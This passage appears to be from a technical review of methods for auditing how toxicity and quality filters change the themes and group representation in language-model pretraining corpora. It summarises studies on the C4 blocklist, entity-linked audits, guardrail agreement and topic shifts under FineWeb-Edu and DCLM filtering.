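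It takes far less work to gather documents on the theme first and measure how many the filter removes. If a filter keeps half of a corpus, a 10% rise in the theme's share means the filter keeps 55% of the theme's documents. About 780 documents are enough to distinguish 55% from 50% with the same significance and power, because the developer already knows the overall removal rate from the filter's records.

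The auditor still has to search several million documents to find 780 on such a rare theme, but a simple keyword search or classifier can do that, and people or a stronger model then need to check only the hits. The main risk is that the hits are unrepresentative. If the search finds only documents that name the theme openly, the audit measures the removal rate only for open mentions. Checking a random sample of the documents that the search missed can reveal large gaps, although a very rare theme may not appear in the sample.

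Stranisci and colleagues used this design, collecting sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned people's gender or regional origin, then measuring how often each filter flagged sentences mentioning each group. They reported Wilson intervals, which give sensible limits even when a filter removes none or all of the documents in a small sample. If a filter removes none of 50 documents, the 95% Wilson interval for its removal rate runs from 0 to about 7%.

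How much a filter changes the balance between two groups in a corpus depends on the ratio of their survival rates, although audits often report the ratio of their removal rates. If a filter removes 2% of the documents about one group and 3% of those about another, the removal rates differ by a factor of 1.5, but the balance barely changes. If it removes 50% and 75%, the factor is still 1.5, but the second group's documents become half as common relative to the first group's.

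### Attitudes and portrayals

The shares of broad topics in a corpus can stay almost the same while the portrayal of a subject changes completely. The label "science and technology" covers a product review of a chatbot, a paper on AI safety and an essay predicting that machines will enslave humanity. In the invented example about AI, where hostile fiction came to dominate the remaining documents about AI, no broad topic's share of the corpus could change by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

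To find such a change, an auditor has to collect the documents on one subject, label each by how it portrays the subject, and calculate the removal rate for each portrayal. The labels should cover friendly and neutral portrayals as well as hostile ones. People disagree more about attitudes than about topics, so the audit needs several labellers and a measure of their agreement. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, two annotators judged whether each of 500 sentences should be removed. They agreed 85% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was only 0.46 out of 1.

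### Finding differences nobody listed

An auditor can train a classifier to tell two corpora apart, then examine the documents it classifies most confidently. Mansour and Heckel (2024) did this for several web corpora made from Common Crawl in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*. Their 160-million-parameter classifier correctly identified whether a text came from C4, RefinedWeb or FineWeb 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On C4 and FineWeb alone, it scored about 87%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

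High classifier accuracy does not show that the themes differ. When Mansour and Heckel stripped line breaks, list markers and similar formatting from the C4 and FineWeb texts, accuracy fell to 72.4%. A simpler classifier that used only word frequencies reached 63.5%. Much of the difference between the datasets therefore came from how the pipelines extracted and laid out the text.

Low accuracy can be misleading too. If a filter discards a fraction *R* of a corpus and changes nothing else, even the best possible classifier can distinguish filtered from unfiltered text with only (50 + 50*R*)% accuracy, because every kept document appears in both corpora. For a filter that removes 9.3%, the limit is below 55%. Training the classifier to distinguish kept documents from removed ones avoids this limit.

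Comparing filtered and unfiltered text is still useful for estimating amplification. If a well-calibrated classifier, trained on equal numbers of documents from each corpus, gives a document a 60% chance of coming from the filtered corpus, documents like it are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as common after filtering. An estimate well above the ceiling of 1/(1 − *R*) suggests that the classifier is overconfident.

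#### Descriptions by language models

A language model can turn samples from two corpora into a description of how they differ. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), Zhong, Snell and colleagues had GPT-3 propose descriptions such as "is military-related" and used a second model to check how often each was true of a larger sample. On 54 tasks with human answers, a 13-billion-parameter version gave a description similar to the human one 7% of the time before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it and adding the checking step raised this to 61%, and a larger version reached 76%. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), telling the model what the user wanted to find out made it correct 12% more often on problems with known answers.

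Recent versions test the descriptions more strictly. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), one model describes the differences between two sets of text. A second model then scores new texts against each description, with the source of each text hidden. A statistical correction limits the proportion of accepted descriptions that are false. The pipeline compares the outputs of two models, but the same steps would work on kept and removed documents.

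The model may also describe what it learned about a subject in training instead of what is in the text. *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) gave Claude Opus a research question about English intensifiers (words such as "very") with and without access to a corpus. Its initial hypotheses were just as competent without the corpus, which mainly helped it test and quantify them. An auditor can check for this problem by shuffling the kept and removed documents together, splitting them in half at random, and asking the model how the halves differ. Any difference it describes did not come from the filter.

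Rare themes are also hard to measure because a model can read only a small sample. If a theme occurs in 1 of 10,000 documents, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing even one document with that theme.

#### Features from sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few active features from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as dogs or sarcasm. Another language model labels each feature by comparing passages where the feature is active with passages where it is not.

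In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared datasets using about 61,500 labelled features. They ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which features appeared, and subtracted each feature's frequency in one dataset from its frequency in the other. In tests with known differences, a judge scored from 0 to 1 how well the top five features matched the right answer. The average score was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of writing. Asking a language model to find differences directly cost two to eight times as much.

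Features that appear together can show how text portrays a subject. In a sample of 5,000 internet comments, Jiang and colleagues found that features for offensive language tended to appear with features for race, gender and religion. They also hid 10 documents with unusual combinations, such as baseball rules explained in slang, among 990 ordinary ones. They recovered these combinations using the features, but a language model found them inconsistently when the documents were reshuffled. An auditor could compare which features appear together before and after filtering.

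A feature dictionary can lack the features an audit needs. The company that released this one had removed many harmful features, which may explain why about 4,000 of its 65,536 features had no label. Such gaps would be a serious weakness in an audit of a toxicity filter. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that a single training run is likely to miss meaningful features that another run would find.

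*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model method with an autoencoder method for finding differences between models' outputs. An improved version of the language-model method was about as accurate and gave broader descriptions. For example, between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it detected that one used more tables, while the autoencoder method detected more pipe and hyphen characters.

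Both methods missed the bias of a model deliberately trained to assume its users were women. Kempf and colleagues found that few of their prompts could have revealed this assumption. Similarly, a random sample of web text may contain too few documents about a group to show how the text portrays it. *LatentDiff* (2026) extends autoencoder features to datasets of millions of images and combines them with estimates of how much more common each kind of image is in one dataset than in another.

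### Tracing behaviour to documents

Training-data attribution starts from something a model does and looks for the training documents responsible. It therefore concerns behaviour, while the other methods measure share or exposure. It estimates, without retraining, how the model would differ if certain documents had been left out. Many attribution methods calculate the small adjustment each training document would make to the model and check whether that adjustment would make the behaviour more or less likely.

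These methods need the trained model's parameters and a lot of computing power, and they can pick out the wrong documents. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) explain that attribution based on a single example can favour documents that share its wording over those that share its meaning. They instead trace behaviour through a direction in the model's internal representations that corresponds to a concept. This matched the performance of a standard method with much less computation, but they tested it on data from training stages after pretraining.

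A theme in a pretraining corpus is usually spread over many documents, so removing any one of them may change almost nothing. *GRASP* (2026) therefore predicts the relative usefulness of whole subsets of pretraining data. Attribution is also hard to check, because researchers rarely know which documents caused a behaviour. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) addresses this by fine-tuning models on invented facts that appear nowhere else, so only the planted documents can be the source. An attitude has no such single source, so good results on invented facts may not carry over to attitudes. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution is especially valuable for explaining why data had an effect, and that the most influential past examples are not necessarily the best ones to train on next.

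### What outsiders can infer from a secret corpus

Outsiders can learn something about a secret corpus from the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because developers often publish it. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in its training text, so the order of the merges shows which pairs were most common. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joined a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that the training text contained a lot of computer code.

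Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this record to estimate the proportions of languages and domains. They counted pairs in sample text from each category *i*. If the tokenizer merged pair *m* at some step, the unknown proportions *α*ᵢ should make *m* at least as common as every other pair *x* at that step:

Σ *α*ᵢ · count of *m* in *i* ≥ Σ *α*ᵢ · count of *x* in *i*

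Thousands of merges give a huge number of such inequalities, and the team solved for the proportions that violated them least. In tests on mixtures of five categories with known proportions, typical errors were about 0.02 percentage points for languages and just over one point for English domains such as books and web pages, which share most of their vocabulary. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, the team estimated that 39% of the training text was not in English.

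In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to individual tokens. A token's number in the vocabulary reflects when the tokenizer created it, and earlier tokens tend to be more common. The relationship between number and frequency is similar across corpora, so the team measured it on known text and used it to estimate token frequencies in hidden text. For SmolLM, an open model whose training data is public, the estimates for single tokens were off by an average of about 6%. When the team combined these estimates to work out the proportions of data sources, the average error was also about 6%, compared with 9% for the 2024 method.

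Tokenizers reveal little about the effects of filtering. Developers can train a tokenizer on different text from the text used to train the model. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23% of the text used to train the first LLaMA tokenizer, while Meta reported that they made up 4.5% of the model's training data. Developers also reuse old tokenizers, which cannot reflect filters applied after those tokenizers were trained. Even a perfect estimate of how often the token "robot" appears would not show whether the text portrays robots as friendly.

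The makeup of a model's training data can also be estimated from the text it generates. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each of many models, prompting them with only a beginning-of-text marker, and sorted the texts by domain. The share of web-like text correlated closely with the share of web text in the training data (*r* = 0.92), but stylistic features matched less well. In a sample this size, a theme found in 1 of 10,000 documents would appear about once, if at all. The method also needs a model without post-training. Mansour and Heckel found that assistants given a single token tend to reply with something like an offer of help.

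### An audit before and after filtering

A developer can answer the questions about share and exposure far more reliably than an outsider, provided the pipeline records what happened to each document. A practical audit could run as follows:

1. Before filtering, list the subjects the filter could affect and the main ways that documents portray each one. Include subjects the filter does not target.
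2. Gather several hundred documents for each portrayal from the unfiltered corpus, using searches that do not rely on the filter's own word list or classifier. Have people check a sample of the labels without knowing which documents the filter will remove.
3. Run the filter and record its decision on every document, as well as the total number of documents and tokens removed.
4. Calculate the removal rate and amplification factor for each portrayal, with confidence intervals, and the ratios between portrayals of the same subject.
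5. Compare kept and removed documents with a language model or autoencoder features to look for differences missing from the list. Test each one on documents that played no part in finding it.
6. After refill and reweighting, count again, weighting each document by the number of times the model will train on it. Report share and exposure separately.
7. Where the balance within a subject has changed substantially, train small matched runs with and without the change and compare how the models write about that subject.

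## Audits of toxicity and harm filters

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4, a web corpus from 2020, with and without its toxicity filter to see what the filter removed.

### The C4 blocklist

The filter was a list of "bad" words originally used to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. It includes slurs and pornographic terms but also the word "sex", and a single match deleted the whole page. The list removed about 8% of C4's documents but 21% of its tokens. Removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for kept pages, because a long page has more chances to contain a banned word.

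Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary to find out what the pages were about. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

The team also searched for 22 identity terms and calculated the pointwise mutual information between each term and removal. This equals log(*r*/*R*), where *r* is the removal rate for documents containing the term and *R* is the rate for the whole corpus. Terms for sexual orientation scored highest, above those for race and ethnicity. The team read a small sample of removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

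However, most of the removed pages in that sample were offensive or sexual. The remaining pages about lesbians and gay men, though fewer, may therefore portray them in a less sexualised way than the unfiltered corpus did, but Dodge and colleagues did not measure this.

Losses also varied by dialect. A classifier assigned each page to the variety of English it most resembled. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These rates imply that African American English fell from about 0.11% of documents to 0.07%, losing more than a third of its share, while White-aligned English rose from about 97.7% to 97.8%. The classifier was trained on tweets, so its labels for longer web pages are uncertain.

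### Linking names to people

In the experimental half of their study, Stranisci and Hardmeier searched for individual people rather than identity words, which find only text that names a group. They used entity linking, which matches a name in a text to a database entry, so an auditor can use facts the text leaves out. A sentence about Toni Morrison then counts as a mention of a woman even if it contains no word for her gender. Few names appear on blocklists, so the search is also largely independent of the filters.

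Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot, each with about 103,000 English pages. They ran software that picks out personal names, searched Wikipedia for each name, and discarded results whose titles were too different from the name. They looked up the rest in a table of 10.8 million people, built mainly from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The table lists people's gender, country of birth, ethnic group and occupation.

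Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people in the table. Stranisci and Hardmeier divided them by gender and by whether the person was Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes African Americans and other minorities in Western countries. They then applied seven filters:

- two word lists, of which the Shutterstock list is the one C4 used and the Hatebase list focuses on racist and misogynist terms;
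- three toxicity classifiers, called Perspective API, FastText and profanity-check;
- two quality classifiers, which keep text resembling either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users voted up.

The table gives the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter removed. The last column gives the percentage of the remaining mentions that refer to women, calculated from those rates with the share formula.

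| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 21.5% |
| FastText | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 21.4% |
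| Quality (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Quality (OpenWebText) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically make women more underrepresented. Most of the filters did reduce women's share of mentions, but only very slightly. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, so women's share of all mentions fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Perspective API removed about 29 mentions of Western women per sample, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the gap between Western women and Western men.

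The quality filters raised women's share of mentions by much more than the word list lowered it. If a developer ran the Shutterstock list and then the OpenWebText-based filter, and the two removed text independently, women would account for about 24.4% of mentions. An audit of the word list alone would show only a drop in women's share, even though the pipeline as a whole increased it.

However, the benchmark may understate the effect of word lists in practice, because it removed only sentences containing a banned word. C4's developers used the same list to delete whole pages, which removed a fifth of their tokens. For example, if deleting whole pages removed 30% of mentions of women and 20% of mentions of men, women's share of mentions would fall from 21.5% to 19.3%.

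The filters also changed which women remained. The people most often mentioned in the samples were actors, writers, singers and politicians. The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed "pornographic actor" more often than any other occupation among Western women, and "model" was among the five most removed for post-colonial women. Neither occupation was among the five most common for its group. For men, the most removed occupations were largely the same as the most common ones in the unfiltered text. Some of women's losses therefore came from removing pornography, as the filters were meant to do. The study only ranks occupations, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

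Entity linking finds only people with a Wikipedia page, so it cannot show how filters affect text about private individuals or whole communities. Wikidata also covers men and Westerners better than other people. Name recognition makes mistakes too, and the study reports using the largest version of its software but links to a small one. Names can also trigger a filter. "Dick" was among the five most frequent matches for the Shutterstock list, probably because it is also a man's name.

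### An audit of text that filters had already flagged

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues reported much larger gaps between groups. They searched for gender and nationality terms as well as names, and tested four filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen a deployed assistant's inputs and outputs. The table shows how often six of these seven systems flagged sentences mentioning each group. The seventh, the classifier HateBERT, flagged almost nothing.

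| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

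According to the study, these rates come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are not removal rates for ordinary web text. That is why the Shutterstock list flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women in this sample but only a few per cent of mentions of women in the earlier benchmark.

Selecting sentences this way can create a gap between groups where none exists. Suppose a list of sexual words flags 20 of 1,000 sentences about group A and 20 of 1,000 about group B. A list of slurs flags another 20 sentences about group A and another 5 about group B. The sexual word list then accounts for 50% of the flagged sentences about group A (20 of 40) and 80% of those about group B (20 of 25), although it flagged both groups equally often. A similar effect may have widened the gap for transgender people, since the Hatebase list contains no slurs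 against them.

The rates may also be based on a different set of sentences from the one described in the study. If every sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for men they add up to only 77%.

The figures for Central America need particular caution because the study does not report how many sentences they are based on. Only 9,975 sentences mentioned any of the 17 world regions it tracked. The flag rates above 95% in three separate systems could come from near-identical sentences on a few adult websites. The confidence intervals assume that sentences are independent, so repeated text would make them too narrow.

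#### What the annotators would keep

The two annotators, both linguistics students, would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences in their sample of 500 and 91.3% of the guardrail-flagged ones. They most often kept sentences for their practical information, such as medical advice, or their political viewpoints. However, the team chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so the figures do not measure how often a filter would be wrong on ordinary web text.

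The two also disagreed on 15% of the 500 sentences. If they were about equally willing to remove text, this disagreement rate and their kappa of 0.46 imply that each would remove about 17% of the sentences, but they would agree on removing only about 9%. Requiring both votes to remove a sentence would keep 91% of them, while requiring only one vote would keep 76%.

The choice of annotators also matters. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed judgments from 16,221 Americans on 102,463 social media comments. For the same comments, the predicted chance of asking for removal was 33% for women and 30% for men. Asian respondents had the highest rate of any racial group, at 39%.

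Chen and Lee then simulated teams of moderators. Moderation removed 22.5% of toxicity, as rated by women, when men made up 10% of the team, but 12% when men made up 90%. A filter trained on such judgments would reflect the standards of the people who made them.

### How little filters agree

Filters that share a purpose often remove different text. In the benchmark, Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and FastText 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective API did, so Perspective API behaved like a version of profanity-check with a higher threshold. But profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText did.

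The Shutterstock word list's most frequent matches included "porn" and "nude", while the Hatebase word list's included "slave", "blacks" and the harmless phrase "married to".

Similar totals can hide such differences. In an earlier study, *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) ran three hate-speech detectors on 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl. The detectors flagged 4.0%, 5.2% and 6.4% of pages. The word-list detector mainly found racial slurs. Another also found debates about racial supremacy and conspiracy theories, and the third often flagged pornography that described violence against ethnic groups.

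Guardrails agree with each other somewhat better. In the June 2026 audit, the kappa between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard was 0.60, while Llama Guard's was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The Shutterstock list agreed moderately with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard (kappas of about 0.50), but the other three filters agreed little with any guardrail. Switching filters may therefore change which kind of harmful text developers remove, and using several filters together brings in the mistakes of each.

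Some of the mistakes come from classifiers that rely on individual words. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services depended too heavily on identity terms such as "gay", which led them to flag harmless text while missing hate that was only implied. The paper suggests that most uses of these terms in the services' training data are hateful.

Classifiers are also less reliable on text unlike their training data. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) ran a classifier built for modern web text on public-domain documents, many from the 18th and 19th centuries. It gave higher toxicity scores to text with many capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army". Word lists were also unreliable on old text. For example, "bitch" always referred to an animal in one collection of historical newspapers.

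### Harmful text that gets through

Filters also leave a lot of harmful text in the data. The June 2026 audit ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, and each guardrail judged between 3,921 and 10,800 of them unsafe. Many of these verdicts concerned problems the filters were not designed to detect, such as privacy and intellectual property, which accounted for about two thirds of Llama Guard's. But MD-Judge classified 2,948 sentences as containing toxic language or harmful portrayals of groups, which three of the four filters target.

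Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, prompted GPT-4o to classify harmful text in a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer corpus. The model labelled pages that promoted a harm as toxic and pages that discussed one neutrally, such as news reports, as topical.

| Kind of page | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
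| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: misinformation and extreme ideology | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: illegal activity | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All toxic pages | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| All topical pages | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Toxic sexual pages were much rarer in both filtered corpora, but hateful pages were slightly more common and ideological ones two to three times as common. C4's blocklist removed about 8% of documents, so it could have raised a theme's share by at most about 8%, which is too little to explain the increase in ideological pages. C4's full set of filters kept only about a third of the documents, so it could have tripled a theme's share. Mendu and colleagues also found fewer shopping sites and more news, health and law in the filtered corpora. The most likely explanation is that general cleaning and quality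 rules removed large amounts of commercial text, which increased the share of everything else, including discussions of harm.

The three sets of pages were separate samples, so this was not a before-and-after comparison. The classifier's errors could also account for part of the increase. The classifier was weakest on hate and violence, partly because it confused pages that reported hateful statements with pages that endorsed them. Topical pages about hate and violence made up 1.2% of Common Crawl and 2.8% of C4. If the classifier mislabelled one in 16 of these pages as toxic, that alone would produce the apparent rise in toxic hate from 0.2% to 0.3%.

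Stranisci and Hardmeier's benchmark provides more direct evidence because they applied quality filters to the same text they had already checked for harm. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. (The paper's text gives 93.5% for the flagged sentences, but its table gives 90.5%.) The OpenWebText-based filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. By the share formula, the two filters increased the share of flagged text by about 6% and 26%. Much of the flagged text may be harmless, given how many flagged sentences the annotators in the later audit would have kept.

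Luccioni and Viviano found a similar pattern in 2021. They scored pages by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, using a model trained on a high-quality source such as Wikipedia. Pages with at least three sexual terms made up 1.36% of their sample but only 0.42% of the third with the lowest perplexity. The share of pages flagged for hate speech differed much less. Two of the three hate speech detectors flagged slightly fewer pages in that third than in the whole sample, and the other flagged slightly more.

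### From removal rates to behaviour

Removal rates put a limit on how much a filter could have changed a corpus, but they do not measure what data a model was trained on or how it behaved. Dodge and colleagues came closest to connecting the data with behaviour by testing UnifiedQA, a question-answering model based on T5, which was pretrained on C4. They gave it 294,000 questions that required a choice between two people, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. Its answers associated "Jewish" with the positive option 67.1% of the time and "Arab" only 37.0% of the time.

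C4 showed the same pattern. In paragraphs mentioning "Jewish", 73.2% of the words that carried sentiment were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap varied by source, from 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles to almost zero in Al Jazeera articles. A filter that changed the balance of news sources could therefore change how a corpus portrays an ethnic group.

Dodge and colleagues note that they did not show the text caused the model's answers. UnifiedQA's later training could also have influenced them. The blocklist's contribution is unknown because they measured sentiment only in the filtered corpus. They also predicted that removing text from and about minorities would make models perform poorly on such text, but did not test this. A test would require training matched models on C4 with and without the blocklist.

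## Audits of quality filters and of text withheld by its owners

Quality filters usually discard far more text than toxicity filters, so they can shift the themes of a corpus much further. C4's blocklist could have raised a theme's share by at most about 8%, but a filter that keeps only the best-scoring 15% of a corpus can multiply that share by almost seven. Developers also lose text because its owners hold the copyright or block AI crawlers. Both kinds of selection can change which themes remain without targeting any of them.

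### How quality filters change topics and formats

Wettig and colleagues measured these changes with their WebOrganizer classifiers. These label each page by topic, such as health or religion, and by format, meaning its style and purpose, such as a tutorial or a product page. The team drafted the categories from existing web directories and revised them after seeing how Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, applied them to sample pages.

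A classifier with 140 million parameters was then trained to reproduce the large model's labels, first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the classifier matched its topic label 93.5% of the time and its format label 91.8% of the time.

The team labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, which heuristic rules and deduplication had already cut from 1.6 trillion. They then scored every page with two widely used quality classifiers and, for each classifier, kept the highest-scoring pages, totalling 30 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu's classifier predicts how educational a language model would rate a page. DCLM-fasttext scores a page by how closely its words and word pairs match those typical of a reference collection that consists mostly of GPT-4 conversations.

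The table shows the share of tokens on selected topics, with the amplification factor in brackets.

| Topic | Unfiltered | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2.3% | 9.0% (4.0) | 3.2% (1.4) |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% (3.8) | 8.4% (2.0) |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% (2.2) | 7.6% (1.2) |
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% (1.7) | 5.7% (1.2) |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% (1.1) | 12.4% (1.6) |
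| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% (0.2) | 8.8% (1.1) |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% (0.2) | 3.8% (0.5) |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% (0.2) | 4.7% (1.5) |
| Fashion and beauty | 2.4% | 0.3% (0.1) | 0.7% (0.3) |
| Adult content | 1.1% | 0.0% (0.0) | 1.3% (1.2) |

Each filter kept about 15% of the corpus, so by these figures FineWeb-Edu kept nearly 60% of the text about history and only about 2% of the text about fashion. Errors by the topic classifier could obscure small changes but are unlikely to explain a fourfold change.

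When the training total is fixed at 30 billion tokens, exposure changes by the same factors. FineWeb-Edu's selection then contains about 2.7 billion tokens of history, compared with 0.7 billion in a random sample.

The two filters often select different material. The share of text about games is nearly eight times as large in DCLM-fasttext's selection as in FineWeb-Edu's. FineWeb-Edu removed almost all adult content, while DCLM-fasttext slightly raised its share. A developer who switched between them to improve benchmark scores would also change how much adult content the model is trained on.

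The mix of formats shifted just as much. FineWeb-Edu raised the share of encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2% of tokens and academic writing from 2.7% to 9.7%, while reducing user reviews from 1.9% to 0.2%. DCLM-fasttext tripled the share of question-and-answer forums and cut product pages from 11.5% to 2.8%.

DCLM-fasttext also reversed the balance between creative writing and news. Creative writing, which includes stories, poems and song lyrics, rose from 1.9% to 5.4% of tokens, while news articles fell from 9.0% to 3.9%. If writing about AI followed the same pattern, stories would make up a much larger share of the training text about AI, even though nobody had filtered for that subject. The published shares cover only broad topics, so they cannot confirm this.

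Filters that use the same criterion can also have opposite effects in different languages. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* describes a Romanian filter that rates educational value on FineWeb-Edu's scale. Food and dining made up similar shares of the unfiltered Romanian and English text, but filtering raised the share in Romanian and lowered it in English. Part of this difference may come from the use of different topic classifiers for the two languages, but developers still cannot assume that an "educational" filter will favour the same subjects in every language.

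### How much of the benefit comes from the mixture

A quality filter may improve a model because it picks better pages, or because it happens to pick more pages on subjects that benchmarks test. To separate these effects, Wettig and colleagues measured the proportions of topics and formats in each filtered dataset. They then drew random pages from the unfiltered corpus in those proportions, which reproduced the filter's mix of topics and formats without its choice of individual pages.

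They trained a model with about 1.4 billion parameters on each dataset. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks.

| Training text | Copying FineWeb-Edu | Copying DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Random pages, filter's topic proportions | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Random pages, filter's format proportions | 52.5 | 52.0 |
| Random pages, filter's topic and format proportions | 53.8 | 52.8 |
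| Pages the filter selected | 54.2 | 55.1 |

Copying FineWeb-Edu's full mixture of topics and formats recovered 84% of that filter's average gain over random pages. Doing the same for DCLM-fasttext recovered 35%, so its benefit depends much more than FineWeb-Edu's does on which pages it picks within each topic and format.

These percentages are less precise than they look because FineWeb-Edu's whole gain is only 2.6 points. An error of half a point in the copied mixture's score would move the 84% by about 19 percentage points. That would not erase the contrast between the filters.

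A different measure suggests that the mixture is only a small part of what these filters change. The team used perplexity to measure how well each model predicted ordinary text from the unfiltered corpus. Perplexity was 12.1 after training on random pages, 14.7 after training on FineWeb-Edu's selection, and only 12.9 after training on data that copied the filter's mixture. For DCLM-fasttext, it was 14.0 with the filter's selection and 12.5 with the copied mixture.

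Most of the difference from ordinary web text therefore came from the choice of pages within each combination of topic and format, so an audit that counts only topics and formats would miss it. Some of this difference is probably harmless, such as fewer misspellings, but it could also include how pages portray a subject.

#### Different benchmarks favour different subjects

Wettig and colleagues also searched for the topic and format proportions that would best suit two popular benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, using predictions from 512 tiny models for each set of categories. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions on many academic subjects. In HellaSwag, a model picks the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday activity.

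| Topic | Unfiltered | Best mix for MMLU | Best mix for HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| History | 2.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 1.1% | 16.5% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 0.1% | 12.3% |
| Fashion and beauty | 2.4% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| Adult content | 1.1% | 0.0% | 2.7% |

The mix for HellaSwag also raised the share of tutorials from 3.6% to 20.2%, probably largely because of where the test's questions come from. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of French-English models, points out that they come from WikiHow, a site of how-to guides, and from video captions.

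The rise in adult content shows that a search with a harmless target can amplify a theme most developers would rather avoid. The rise may partly be noise, since Wettig and colleagues warn that the predicted mixtures are based on relatively few small training runs, but a developer who used the mixture without checking it would still get the extra adult content.

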